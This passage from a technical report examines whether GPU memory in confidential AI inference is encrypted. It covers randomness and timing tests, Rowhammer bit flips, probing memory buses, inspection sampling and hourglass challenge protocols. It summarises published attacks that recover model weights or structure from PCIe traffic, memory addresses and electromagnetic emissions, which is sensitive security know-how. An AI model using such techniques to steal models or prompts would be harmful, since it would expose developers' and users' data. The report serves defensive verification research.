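The wiping route matters to customers who use the same GPU one after another. The GPU checks the signature on each wipe command, so the host can't change what the command erases. But the host can tamper with the signal that the wipe has finished, and might be able to make the driver reuse memory before the wipe is done. The researchers recommend stronger protection for this route.

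The CUDA route matters most because it carries the weights and prompts, but the software that runs it is closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw this software fetch the session keys for encrypted transfers, and they describe the rest of their account as "reasoned speculation".

Asad and Grunseid partly filled this gap on a B200. While copying 8.25 GiB of data from the GPU to the CVM, they counted calls to the decryption function in OpenSSL, the library that NVIDIA's software uses. The 17,505 calls processed 8.44 GiB in total, which is good evidence that bulk data crosses the PCIe link encrypted. The test works because software on the CPU does the decryption, so the tester can count the function calls. It could not detect encryption in a GPU's memory controllers, which would happen entirely in hardware.

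### Testing whether memory looks random

Well-encrypted data looks random, unlike model weights, so an operator might offer the customer a copy of the GPU's raw memory, called a dump, to test for randomness.

Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the remaining digits. The exponent gives the number's rough size. Most weights in a model are similar in size, so nearly all of them use one of a few exponents. *LCT* (2026), a paper on compressing such data, found that 9 to 11 of the 256 possible exponents covered at least 99% of each large group of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

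Suppose the weights in one layer are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64. One byte of each weight holds the sign and the first seven bits of the exponent. This byte is 60 for weights between 1/128 and 1/32, and 188 for weights between -1/32 and -1/128. The table shows how often each byte value would occur.

| Value of the byte | Plaintext weights | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
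| 60 or 188 | 57.2% | 0.8% |
| 59 or 187 | 28.3% | 0.8% |
| 58 or 186 | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| 61 or 189 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Any of the other 248 values | 2.5% | 96.9% |

The eight most common values in the plaintext make up over 97% of it but only about 3% of the ciphertext, so twenty sampled weights would be enough to tell the two apart. Compression also works as a test because ciphertext does not compress. *ZipServ* (2026) calculates that BF16 weights from Llama, Mistral and Qwen models could be losslessly compressed by a factor of about 1.5.

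A user's data has similar patterns. *LEXI* (2026) recorded a small model's activations and caches as well as its weights, and found that their 8-bit exponents carried at most about 3 bits of information. Storing weights in fewer bits doesn't remove the patterns. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports that even in 4-bit weights, a few values appear far more often than the rest.

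The difficulty is knowing where the dump came from. A program on the GPU can't make a dump of ciphertext, because the hardware decrypts everything it reads. If the operator hands over a file that looks random, the customer has only the operator's word that it came from the HBM. The operator could have encrypted a copy of the weights on a laptop, or simply saved the output of a random number generator. The customer can't decrypt the file to check, because a memory encryption key is supposed never to leave the chip. (Timed challenges try to get around this problem by making the right ciphertext slow to produce on demand.)

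A genuine dump can also mislead. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes a way to run a model on a GPU from losslessly compressed weights. Compression removes the patterns that a randomness test detects, so compressed weights can look nearly random without encryption. Conversely, a dump can show the patterns of plaintext weights even if the memory is encrypted, because the hardware may decrypt the data during copying.

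Randomness tests are useful only when the tester captures the data and knows that nothing decrypted it on the way. A tester can meet both conditions for staging buffers and for signals that a probe records from a memory bus.

### Whether speed reveals encryption

Encryption takes work, but a slowdown in confidential mode doesn't necessarily show that the memory is encrypted. NVIDIA tested this mode on its B300 GPUs using a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput was 1.0% to 7.5% lower with the mode on. The largest loss came with 1,024-token prompts and 128 simultaneous requests. With 8,192-token prompts, the loss was at most 3.6%.

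Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the sources of overhead on a B200. They compared runs on the same machine, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and whether the virtual machine was confidential. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput, while standard software often lost 30% to 40%.

They traced much of the loss to how the CPU submits work to the GPU. Each submission took 3.5 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on. They then simulated generating one token for a batch of eight requests, which took about 181 submissions.

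| How the CPU submits the work | Mode off | Mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
| Recorded in advance as a single unit | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

Both methods do the same calculations and should read about the same amount of data from GPU memory. If slow memory encryption had caused the extra time, submitting the work as a single unit wouldn't have removed it. Another software change, copying each new token back to the CPU in the background, cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as with confidential mode off.

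When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting NVLink traffic also slows it down. Asad and Grunseid measured copies between GPUs as about 11% to 18% slower. They attribute the whole slowdown on their machine to work submission and NVLink encryption.

These results rule out some kinds of memory encryption. With the improved software, a 72-billion-parameter model on a single B200 was at most 0.6% slower in confidential mode when handling up to 32 requests of ordinary length. If confidential mode turned on an authentication tag for every 64 bytes, or counters with an integrity tree, the extra memory traffic should have caused a much larger slowdown, especially with one request.

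The test can't rule out AES-XTS, which adds no memory traffic. The comparison would also miss encryption that is always on, because it would slow both runs equally. The B200's speed is therefore what one would expect from either unencrypted HBM or HBM with fast, simple encryption.

NVIDIA's test on the B300 has the same limitation. Longer prompts make the GPU read more of the KV cache from memory, so slow memory encryption should reduce performance more as prompts get longer. NVIDIA measured a smaller loss with longer prompts at most request levels. This is only weak evidence against slow memory encryption, because longer prompts also change how much arithmetic and communication the GPUs do.

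A large slowdown in confidential mode would not prove that GPU memory is encrypted. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested one H100 as it switched between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher with confidential mode off. They attribute the difference mainly to encrypting and decrypting the models while loading them onto the GPU. The H100's HBM is unencrypted, so memory encryption cannot have caused any of this slowdown.

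Measuring the delay of single reads would be a better test, because AES-XTS has to finish decrypting each block before the GPU can use it. A tester could measure the delay with confidential mode on and off, using an H100 as a control. Extra delay on another GPU would suggest encryption, though it could have other causes. Neither Blackwell benchmark reports such a measurement. Confidential mode also complicates the measurement by disabling NVIDIA's usual event timers and profiling tools, which could leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid used a timer register on the GPU instead.

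### What a flipped bit can show

Memory errors can reveal encryption because they happen in the memory cells, before any decryption. Suppose that one stored bit flips by accident.

| What the memory holds | What a program reads afterwards |
|---|---|
| Plaintext | One wrong bit |
| AES-XTS ciphertext | About 64 wrong bits in a 16-byte block |
| Counter-based ciphertext without authentication | One wrong bit |
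| Ciphertext with an authentication tag | An error, if the hardware checks the tag |

If one bit flips in memory encrypted with AES-XTS, the whole 128-bit block decrypts to scrambled data, because AES mixes all the bits in a block. Counter-based encryption combines each bit with only one bit of the pad, so a flip changes a single bit, just as it would in unencrypted memory. Reading back a single wrong bit therefore rules out AES-XTS but not counter-based encryption.

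Researchers can cause such errors on purpose with Rowhammer, an attack in which a program activates some rows of memory cells so often that charge leaks from nearby rows. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, flipping eight bits in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA A6000, each in a different row. Every error changed a single bit (one byte went from 10101010 to 10101011, for example), so the card was not using AES-XTS on this data. Nobody had claimed that the A6000, which is one generation older than the H100, encrypted its memory, but the experiment shows that the method can work.

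In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) later caused far more errors, between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, on four workstation cards of the same generation, including the A6000. They also used flips to take over a computer by corrupting the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. Each entry they attacked was 16 bytes long, and they had to predict which address it would contain after the error. AES-XTS would have turned the entire entry into unpredictable data, so the attack also indicates that the A6000 doesn't encrypt its page tables with AES-XTS.

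These tests don't show whether newer GPUs encrypt their memory, because a card without bit flips could have encrypted or unencrypted memory. The two teams found no flips on the A100 or the A30, which use HBM, and the 2026 team found none on several newer cards with GDDR memory. The attacks may still improve, and *GPUBreach* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's security notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may also be vulnerable.

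Error correction makes the results harder to interpret. HBM3 and GDDR7 chips can correct a single wrong bit themselves, so the error may never reach a program. When several bits flip together, the correction can fail and add new errors. With error correction on, the 2026 team recorded 94 detectable but uncorrectable errors on the A6000, each changing 2 to 13 bits. A tester who expected one wrong bit could mistake these for signs of encryption. However, AES-XTS would change about 64 bits in a block, and the extra errors from failed correction always appeared at fixed positions relative to the original flips.

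The RTX PRO 6000 would be a good card to test, since NVIDIA says it encrypts its memory. In confidential mode, one customer has the whole GPU, so they could attack their own data without affecting anyone else's. If the resulting errors scrambled whole blocks with confidential mode on but changed only a few bits with it off, the customer would have strong evidence of encryption without relying on NVIDIA's signed report, though they still wouldn't know who could obtain the key.

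But nobody appears to have published such a test, and the 2025 team left attacks in confidential mode for future work. An operator might also object to the test because each uncorrectable error on the A6000 stopped every program until someone reset the GPU, and the card permanently retired the damaged row. Less than 18 hours of hammering produced nine such errors in one bank of memory, which qualified the card for return to NVIDIA as defective.

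## Physical inspection of memory buses and chips

The encryption engine is on the processor chip, so the wires from that chip to the memory carry the engine's output. An instrument on those wires can record ciphertext directly, which a program on the GPU can't do. If a tester writes known values and the wires carry something else, the tester has evidence of encryption that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's claims or signature.

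### Reaching the wires

The difficulty of the measurement depends mostly on where the wires run.

| Memory | Data lines | Speed of each line | Where the lines run | What a probe requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server DDR5 | 64 per module | About 5 billion bits per second | Through a socket | A plug-in interposer |
| GDDR7 on the RTX PRO 6000 | 512 | About 25 billion | Along the circuit board | Altering the card |
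| HBM3 on the H100 | 5,120 | About 5 billion | Inside the package, beneath the chips | Opening the package |

TEE.fail showed that DDR memory buses are relatively easy to tap, and KU Leuven's interposer for older servers cost under 50 euros. An inspector could use similar equipment to confirm that a CPU's memory is encrypted.

GDDR chips are soldered to the board, so there is no socket for an interposer, and each line is about five times as fast. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang et al.) notes that addresses on a GDDR5 bus are much easier to capture than data because they change at a lower frequency. An attacker can study access patterns from the addresses alone, but an inspector needs the data to check whether it is encrypted.

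The inspector may need to probe only a few lines from one memory chip, as long as they control what the program writes. They can write two values that differ in a single bit to the same address and compare the signals. With plaintext or simple scrambling, one bit on the wires changes. With AES-XTS, about half the bits in that 16-byte block change. With counter-based encryption, about half change even if the two values are identical. This test is better than checking whether the signals look random, because some memory controllers scramble data to avoid electrically troublesome patterns, and scrambled data looks random without being secure.

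HBM lines are no faster than DDR5 lines, but they are much harder to reach. According to *BOLT* (2025), a design for hiding memory access patterns, they run through a slice of silicon inside the package. (Engineers call this slice a silicon interposer. It is a normal part of the product and has nothing to do with the attack tool of the same name.)

### How strong is the case that HBM can't be probed?

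Nobody appears to have published a read-out of a working GPU's HBM using an interposer or any other physical tap. That is some evidence that such a read-out is difficult, but there don't seem to be any published reports of failed attempts either.

Those who consider HBM safe, including NVIDIA's designers, base their argument on how the package is built. Gu and colleagues point to its dense connections and protective layers, but they do so when describing what their threat model excludes, and they cite no experiment.

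Laboratories probe the insides of other chips. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs, describes two approaches. Front-side probing makes contact with the metal wiring from above, which is hard because probes are large compared with the wires and the gaps between them. Some smart cards also have a shield over the wiring. Back-side probing goes through the silicon from the other side. *SALSy* (2023), a paper on secure chip layout, calls back-side probing more invasive and destructive because it requires removing the packaging. Neither paper tests a GPU or HBM.

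Inspecting a GPU's silicon doesn't have to damage it. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) mapped the layout of the GPU in NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer whose GPU chip has no cover. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so they could do this through the back of the chip without etching anything away. But the Jetson has no HBM, and they were not trying to read its memory. Removing an H100's cover would expose the tops of the chips but leave the memory wiring buried underneath.

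The risk of destroying the chip also deters an operator less than a thief. A thief who steals one running server gets one attempt, but an operator could buy spare cards, modify them until one survived, and put that card into service. The customer would then load the weights onto it as usual. If 19 out of 20 attempts failed, the operator would use up about 20 cards for each success. The surviving card would have the same identity key and firmware as before, so it could presumably still produce a valid attestation report.

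HBM stacks have their own test connections, which manufacturers use to find faults. An attacker who could reach these from outside a finished package might be able to read the memory without touching its wiring or going through the GPU's firewalls. Confidential mode disables the GPU's debugging port, but a cautious customer should also ask whether the memory's test connections are closed.

University laboratories can already study HBM chips in some detail. In *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) measured how easily bits flip in a real HBM2 chip. They found that error rates differed by up to 79% between channels, and that the chip had defences its maker had not disclosed. However, their study was about memory errors and doesn't show that anyone could tap the connection between an HBM stack and a GPU.

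Another possible route is data remanence, the traces that data leaves in memory after someone erases it or cuts the power. DRAM stores bits as electric charge that takes time to leak away, so an attacker can quickly move a DDR module to another machine and read what remains. HBM is harder to separate from its GPU, so the attacker would probably have to restart the same GPU and read the memory before anything wiped it. This is harder because the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. GDDR chips can be removed from the board, but this takes heat, which makes the charge leak faster. No published test appears to show how long data stays readable in an H100 or an RTX PRO 6000.

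Memory encryption would clearly protect against remanence better than a firewall, which stops working when the power is off. Ciphertext left in memory stays unreadable if the key was held only in circuits that lose their contents at power-off.

A thief with an hour in the server room probably can't read an H100's HBM, but a well-funded laboratory with months to work and a supply of spare cards might be able to. DDR interposers also once seemed to require an expensive laboratory, although DDR's sockets make it easier to tap than HBM. HBM's packaging also obstructs honest inspectors, so no one has yet demonstrated a way to confirm by measurement what an HBM stack contains during inference.

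### What an observer sees

Suppose that someone has a perfect tap on the memory of a GPU that is running the 70 GB model from earlier.

If the memory is unencrypted, the observer can capture essentially all the model's weights by recording memory traffic while the GPU generates one token, because the GPU reads them for each token. The recording would take about 44 milliseconds on a card with the RTX PRO 6000's bandwidth. The observer can also read the KV cache and any activations that leave the chip.

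With deterministic encryption, the observer can't read the weights but can see when data repeats, a weakness TEE.fail exploited. If the server processes the same opening instructions for two users and writes the results to the same addresses, the same ciphertext appears twice.

With counter-based encryption, every write produces new ciphertext, so these repetitions disappear. The ciphertext of the weights is still the same on each pass because the GPU reads the weights without rewriting them, but this reveals only that they haven't changed.

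In all three cases, the observer can see which addresses the GPU uses, when it uses them and how much data it moves. The GPU reads through the weights once per token, so the observer can count the tokens in an answer. The amount of KV cache it reads indicates the length of the conversation. At 1.3 GB for 4,000 tokens, or about 325 KB per token, 650 MB of reads would suggest a conversation of about 2,000 tokens. Serving many users together would make these estimates less precise.

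In principle, the addresses could reveal the prompt even if the memory's contents were encrypted. A language model starts by looking up each input token in a table with one row per token. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this table has 128,256 rows of 8,192 numbers. At one byte per number, row *r* starts 8,192 × *r* bytes into the table. An observer who saw a read starting 40,960,000 bytes into the table could calculate that the token was number 5,000 and look it up in the model's public vocabulary. Caches and shuffled memory layouts would make this harder on a real GPU, and none of the experiments described below attempted it.

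Oblivious RAM, a family of techniques, can hide the addresses by repeatedly moving data and making extra accesses, so that an observer can't link an address to its contents. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, an earlier version of *DeepSniffer*, estimate that this uses up to ten times the memory bandwidth. With a tenfold increase, an H100 generating 48 tokens per second would slow to about 5.

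HBM's packaging hides addresses from someone with a probe, but *BOLT* notes that information about access patterns can still leak through the host, because GPUs depend heavily on it to manage memory and execution.

### Models recovered from traffic and emissions

The most complete theft came from unencrypted PCIe traffic. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, attached a commercial protocol analyser to the links of three NVIDIA consumer cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. Only 1% to 2% of the packets were useful, and NVIDIA doesn't document its command formats, so the team first worked out the formats by running models they already knew. They could then rebuild an unknown image classifier, including its weights, after watching it process one image. Rebuilding took 5 to 17 minutes, and the copies had the same accuracy as the originals on 10,000 test images.

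Confidential mode encrypts the PCIe payloads, which should stop this attack on an H100. But *Hermes Attack* also shows that undocumented formats provide little protection once an attacker has the plaintext. Someone who tapped an unencrypted GDDR bus would face a similar decoding problem, and could recover the model by solving it.

Encrypting the data still leaves the addresses readable, and Hu and colleagues tried to recover a model's structure from them. Their method infers which type of layer produced each burst of reads and writes by using the surrounding bursts as context, much as speech recognition uses surrounding words to identify an unclear one. On an NVIDIA K40, the predicted sequence of layers had an error rate of 4% for the image classifier ResNet34 and 13% for the more complicated NASNet. They also used the extracted structure of another classifier to build a lookalike model.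 Images designed to fool the lookalike fooled the original 75.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% when they built lookalikes without knowing the structure.

However, they used NVIDIA's profiling software to produce the information that a physical probe of the K40 would have captured. A real probe would give noisier data, but the method might cope with that. Adding 30% random noise to the traffic volumes raised the average error rate from about 8% to 16%.

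*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes a two-stage attack that also recovered information about the weights from a custom accelerator with encrypted memory.

1. Each layer reads the results that the previous layer has just written, so a read from a recently written address marks the start of a new layer. The sizes of the memory regions then limit what the layer's dimensions can be. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, this left only 24 possible structures.
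2. The accelerator saved time by not storing results that were zero. The attacker adjusted the input until a result switched between zero and another value, and used the switching points to calculate the ratio of each weight to its bias, a constant that the layer adds.

The second stage depends on skipping zeros, which GPU software for language models doesn't generally do. The first stage is more relevant because a language model's layers also pass results to one another through memory.

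Other attacks use electromagnetic emissions. Some of these emissions come from the arithmetic units, where the data is always plaintext, so memory encryption can't prevent attacks that use them. Wang and Oswald write that GPUs tend to emit more observable signals than CPUs because GPUs use more power and bandwidth.

To recover a weight, the attacker runs the model on known inputs and records the emissions. They then calculate the signal expected for each possible value of the weight and choose the value whose signal best matches the recordings. Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano that required about 15 million recordings over 10 days.

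Horvath and colleagues needed far fewer recordings on the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They modelled the combined power use of a group of 32 threads instead of a single thread. With a probe close to the chip, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network, typically from a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer. Combining several signals cut the number to little more than 10,000 for one weight.

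They also pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090 running a Llama model with one billion parameters, and detected emissions from 100 cm away through glass. With 300,000 recordings, they could tell statistically whether a particular weight was fixed or changing. They describe this part of their work as exploratory. Recovering a single 16-bit weight could require testing up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations, and the attacker would also have to hold some of the model's internal values constant, perhaps by causing faults with a laser.

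A model with 70 billion weights is also about 240 million times larger than the recovered layer, so stealing all of it this way looks impractical for now. A fine-tuned model could be an easier target, because an attacker who already has the public base model needs only the small set of weights the developer added or changed.

A model's structure leaks much more easily. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recorded signals from five consumer GPUs with an antenna and a software-defined radio small enough to hide in a backpack. Their method identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and settings such as layer sizes with 94.0% accuracy. It worked from up to 6 metres away. The signals rose and fell with the GPU's DRAM accesses, so they carried some of the same timing and volume information as a tap on the memory bus. Developers who want to keep a model's structure secret therefore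 can't rely on memory encryption alone.

### How many machines to inspect

Where a probe is feasible, a customer or regulator could inspect some of an operator's machines and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose that a share *p* of the machines is unprotected and the inspector picks *n* at random from a large fleet. The chance of missing every unprotected machine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that must be at most 0.05, so

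*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

which is roughly 3 ÷ *p* when *p* is small.

| Share of machines unprotected | Machines to inspect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An inspector who checks 59 machines and finds no problem can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% are unprotected, but can't conclude that all of them are protected. A small fleet requires somewhat fewer inspections. If 10 machines out of 1,000 are unprotected, the inspector needs to check 258, compared with 299 in a much larger fleet with the same unprotected share. An unreliable test requires more inspections. If 10% of machines are unprotected and the probe detects only half of the unprotected machines it is used on, finding one takes 59 inspections instead of 29.

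Sampling works better for protecting prompts than for protecting weights. If 1% of the machines are unprotected and the operator spreads requests evenly, about 1% of the prompts are exposed. But each machine may hold the whole model, so one unprotected machine is enough to expose the weights. To have a 95% chance of finding a single unprotected machine among 1,000, an inspector would have to check 950. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. If there were only a few dozen machines, an inspector could check every one.

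The calculation also assumes that the inspector chooses from a complete list of machines. An operator could leave some off the list, or run the customer's model on a machine that the inspector never sees.

### What an inspector can check

Inspecting GDDR is harder to organise than inspecting DDR because the inspector has to alter the card. Inspectors could take a sample of cards to a laboratory, but this would mostly test the first of the five claims, that the chip can encrypt its memory. The laboratory would choose the settings, so the result wouldn't show whether encryption was on in the operator's data centre. To test that, the probe has to be in place while the machine is serving the model.

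An inspector who probes GPU memory may see the secrets that encryption is meant to protect, because if the memory is unencrypted, the probe records the customer's weights and prompts. The inspector could load test data instead, but the measurement would then be weaker evidence about the real workload. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it is built. One approach is an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement and displays only "yes" or "no". A memory probe could work the same way, but the operator and customer would both have to trust the device.

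Even a perfect measurement doesn't show who has the key, because the wires would carry the same kind of ciphertext if the operator had kept a copy.

### The day after an inspection

A measurement applies to one machine at one time. After the inspector leaves, the operator can reset the GPU with protection off, replace the card or move the model to another server. Suppose the operator turns protection off on a machine for one random day in every 30. A single unannounced visit has a 1 in 30 chance of catching this, and the inspector would need 89 visits on random days for a 95% chance. If the operator gets an hour's warning before each visit, even unlimited visits may not be enough.

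Tamper-evident seals can cover part of the time between visits. An inspector who finds a seal intact has reason to think nobody has opened the server to swap the card or install an interposer. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, but a seal adds evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the guards. For an H100, a seal could partly make up for the lack of memory encryption, although it would reveal probing only afterwards, when the weights might already have been stolen. Technicians also have to open servers for repairs, and an inspector would have to supervise each repair or repeat the check afterwards.

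Some enclosures react to tampering instead of only recording it. *Defense-in-Depth* describes a sensor that erases the memory by connecting it to ground when it detects an intrusion. This erasure can fail if enough charge remains for an attacker to recover the contents, a problem called data remanence.

Seals give evidence that the hardware hasn't changed since the inspection, but they don't detect software changes, such as turning off confidential mode. Regular attestation is better suited to detecting those, because each new attestation report gives evidence about the hardware's firmware and settings.

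Alternatively, the chip could keep a record that an inspector can check later. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying rules on large AI training runs would have chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve. A GPU could similarly log every change to its memory encryption, so that each inspection covered the whole period since the previous one. But the GPU's firmware would write that log, so the inspector would again have to rely on the manufacturer.

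## Challenge protocols that try to prove data is stored encrypted

A customer who can't visit the data centre can still send the machine challenges and time its responses. Researchers first developed this idea for cloud storage. In *Hourglass Schemes* (2012), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues asked how a storage provider could prove that it keeps a customer's files encrypted when it also holds the key. The provider needs the key to process the files or serve them to authorised users. An operator running a language model is in a similar position because the weights have to be plaintext when the model uses them.

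### Why asking for ciphertext is not enough

Asking the provider for randomly chosen blocks of the encrypted file doesn't prove that the provider stores the file encrypted, because a provider that stores only plaintext can encrypt each block when asked for it. Asad and Grunseid measured AES at 13.9 GB/s on one CPU core. At that speed, encrypting a 4 KB block takes 0.3 microseconds. A reply over the internet often takes tens of milliseconds, so the customer wouldn't notice the extra time.

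Asking for the whole encrypted file doesn't help either, because returning it shows only that the provider can produce the ciphertext, not that the provider stores it.

### How an hourglass scheme works

An hourglass scheme makes the right answer slow or resource-intensive to produce on demand. The plaintext file *F* is encrypted as *G*, and the provider stores a third form, *H*, which is easy to turn back into *G* but hard to create from it. The scheme has three phases.

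1. The provider encrypts *F* and sends *G* to the customer. It uses a different key for each block, so it can reveal the keys to a few blocks that the customer picks at random without giving away the rest. The customer checks that those blocks decrypt correctly.
2. The customer applies the hourglass function to *G* to get *H*, and keeps a short checksum for recognising correct blocks later. The provider stores *H* and is supposed to delete the other two versions.
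3. At unpredictable times, the customer asks for random blocks of *H* and starts a timer. An honest provider reads them from disk. A provider that kept only *F* has to encrypt and transform the data first, so its answer arrives late.

Both kinds of spot check need only a few dozen samples to be reliable. The first works like the random inspection of machines, so checking 59 blocks gives a 95% chance of catching a provider that encrypted 5% of the file's blocks wrongly. In the third phase, a provider that can answer a share *α* of the possible challenges in time passes *t* independent challenges with probability *α*^*t*. If it has 90% of *H* on disk and can't rebuild the rest in time, it has a 90% chance of passing one challenge but only a 0.5% chance of passing fifty in a row.

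A simple hourglass function uses a hash *h* with a 40-bit output. For each 40-bit block of *G*, the provider searches for an input that hashes to that block and stores the input instead. Recovering the block takes one hash, while finding the input takes about a trillion attempts. But even an honest provider has to do this search for every block, and a 1 GB file has 200 million blocks, so Van Dijk and colleagues designed more practical functions.

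### Three hourglass functions

Making every block of *H* depend on the whole file isn't enough to prevent cheating. Encrypting the file in a chain, once forwards and once backwards, creates that dependence, but a provider could keep the plaintext plus some widely spaced blocks from the chain and quickly rebuild any stretch between them.

The butterfly function avoids this shortcut. It splits *G* into *n* blocks of 16 bytes and encrypts them together in pairs, with different pairings in each of log₂ *n* rounds. After one round each block depends on two original blocks, after two rounds on four, and so on. A 1 GB file needs 26 rounds. Suppose that a cheating provider can read at most a share *ε* of the file before the time limit, and wants to pass *t* challenges with probability *α*. Besides the plaintext, it then has to store at least

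*s′* ≥ min{*α*^(1/*t*) (1 − *ε*) *S*, (1 − *ε*) *S* + log₂ *α*^(1/*t*)}

where *S* is the size of the file in bits. If it can read 5% of the file in time and wants to pass a single challenge with 99% probability, the first term gives 0.99 × 0.95, so it needs extra storage equal to 94% of the file.

The permutation function uses no cryptography and relies on the slowness of spinning disks, which take about 6 milliseconds to move to a new position. It cuts each 4 KB encrypted block into 512 pieces and scatters them across *H*. An honest provider can fetch a block of *H* with one movement of the disk head. A provider with only the plaintext may have to visit 512 places, encrypt the block at each and take one piece from it, which takes about 3 seconds. If *m* is the number of pieces and *b* is the most blocks it could read in time, the extra storage it needs is at least

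*s′* ≥ (2*α* − 1) × (*m* − *b*) ÷ (*m* − 1) × *S*

For an 8 GB file and a limit of 6 milliseconds, *b* is 48, so passing with 99% probability requires 89% extra storage.

The third function replaces timing with RSA signatures. The customer signs every block of *G*, gives the signed blocks to the provider and destroys the private key. The provider can turn a signature back into the original block, but it can't feasibly recreate a missing signature, however long it has. This method works on any storage device, but it is slow, and van Dijk and colleagues consider it mainly of theoretical interest. They suggest signing each 2,048-bit block at least 25 times in succession to stop the provider from saving space by storing shortened signatures.

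### What the Amazon experiments found

Van Dijk and colleagues tested the butterfly and permutation functions on Amazon's EC2 cloud, using rented machines for both the provider and the customer. These are some of the response times for the permutation function.

| File size | Blocks requested | Provider storing *H* | Provider storing only plaintext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 2 | 0.05 s | 8.4 s |
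| 2 GB | 8 | 0.11 s | 26.8 s |
| 4 GB | 2 | 0.05 s | 30.3 s |
| 4 GB | 8 | 0.09 s | 121.4 s |

The longest time, 121 seconds for reads scattered across the file, somewhat overstates how long a cheater would need. Amazon's disks delivered about 95 MB/s when read in order, so a cheater could have read the whole 4 GB file in about 43 seconds. That is still hundreds of times slower than an honest provider's response. Spreading the plaintext over many disks would help the cheater more, but matching an honest provider would take roughly 512 independent disks, and Amazon's storage seemed to allow only an eightfold speed-up.

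Timing the responses cannot stop a provider from storing *H* to answer the challenges and keeping a plaintext copy as well. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the problem as inherent when the provider manages the keys, but they argue that keeping a second copy is a waste of money.

At Amazon's prices, storing an extra 8 GB cost 80 cents a month. Recovering the plaintext from *H* cost about 8 cents with the butterfly function and a quarter of a cent with the permutation function. A provider would therefore save money by not keeping the plaintext if it needed it less than about ten times a month with the butterfly function, or about 330 times with the permutation function. This is a good reason to expect a careless or cost-cutting provider not to keep the plaintext, but 80 cents a month would not deter someone who wants to steal a valuable model.

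### Testing the idea on GPU memory

Like other software tests, a challenge can't detect a GPU's built-in memory encryption, but it could test encryption applied by software. The operator would keep *H* in GPU memory, and a program would decrypt parts of it inside the chip as the model needed them. In principle, this could work even on an H100.

The first difficulty is that GPU memory is much faster than a spinning disk. Under the permutation function, a cheater must gather 512 blocks, which total about 2 MB. An H100 can read that much in about a microsecond, and one CPU core could encrypt it in about 150 microseconds. The cheater's delay, which was 3 seconds on a spinning disk, is now shorter than the normal variation in internet latency.

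The butterfly function does better because a cheater has to read most of the model. For the 70 GB model used earlier, a time limit that lets the cheater read only 5% of it would be

0.05 × 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 1 millisecond

A customer on the internet couldn't enforce this limit, though a verifier with a machine in the same data centre could. Even there, an operator who spread the plaintext over eight H100s could read it eight times as fast, which would cut the limit to 0.13 milliseconds.

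The honest operator has a worse problem, because inference needs the plaintext for every token. A 70 GB model has about 4.4 billion 16-byte blocks, so inverting the butterfly function takes about 32 rounds, or 140 billion block operations. If the GPU could do 209 billion a second, the rate ordinary AES would need to keep up with an H100's memory, each token would take at least 0.67 seconds instead of 0.021. The RSA function would require about 6.8 billion RSA operations per token.

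Every block depends on the whole file, so the operator also has to store a partly decrypted model while undoing the butterfly, and an 80 GB GPU doesn't have room for both that and *H*. If the operator overwrote *H*, they couldn't answer the next challenge. They could instead transform each of the model's 80 layers separately and decrypt one at a time, but a cheater would then have to read only one layer to answer a challenge. That takes 0.26 milliseconds, so a time limit set at 5% of that would be 13 microseconds.

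The economic argument also reverses. A storage provider might need the plaintext a few times a month, but an H100 generating 48 tokens per second would pass the break-even point of 330 uses in seven seconds. An operator who had to keep *H* for the challenges would have good reason to put plaintext weights on a second GPU and serve every customer from it.

Challenges are even less suited to prompts. A user can prepare *H* for a file that doesn't change, but the KV cache grows by about 325 KB with every token, and the user would have to run the model to know what the cache should contain. Hourglass schemes are more plausible for weights on disk, before the operator loads them, than for anything in GPU memory during inference.

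### Filling the memory so that no copy fits

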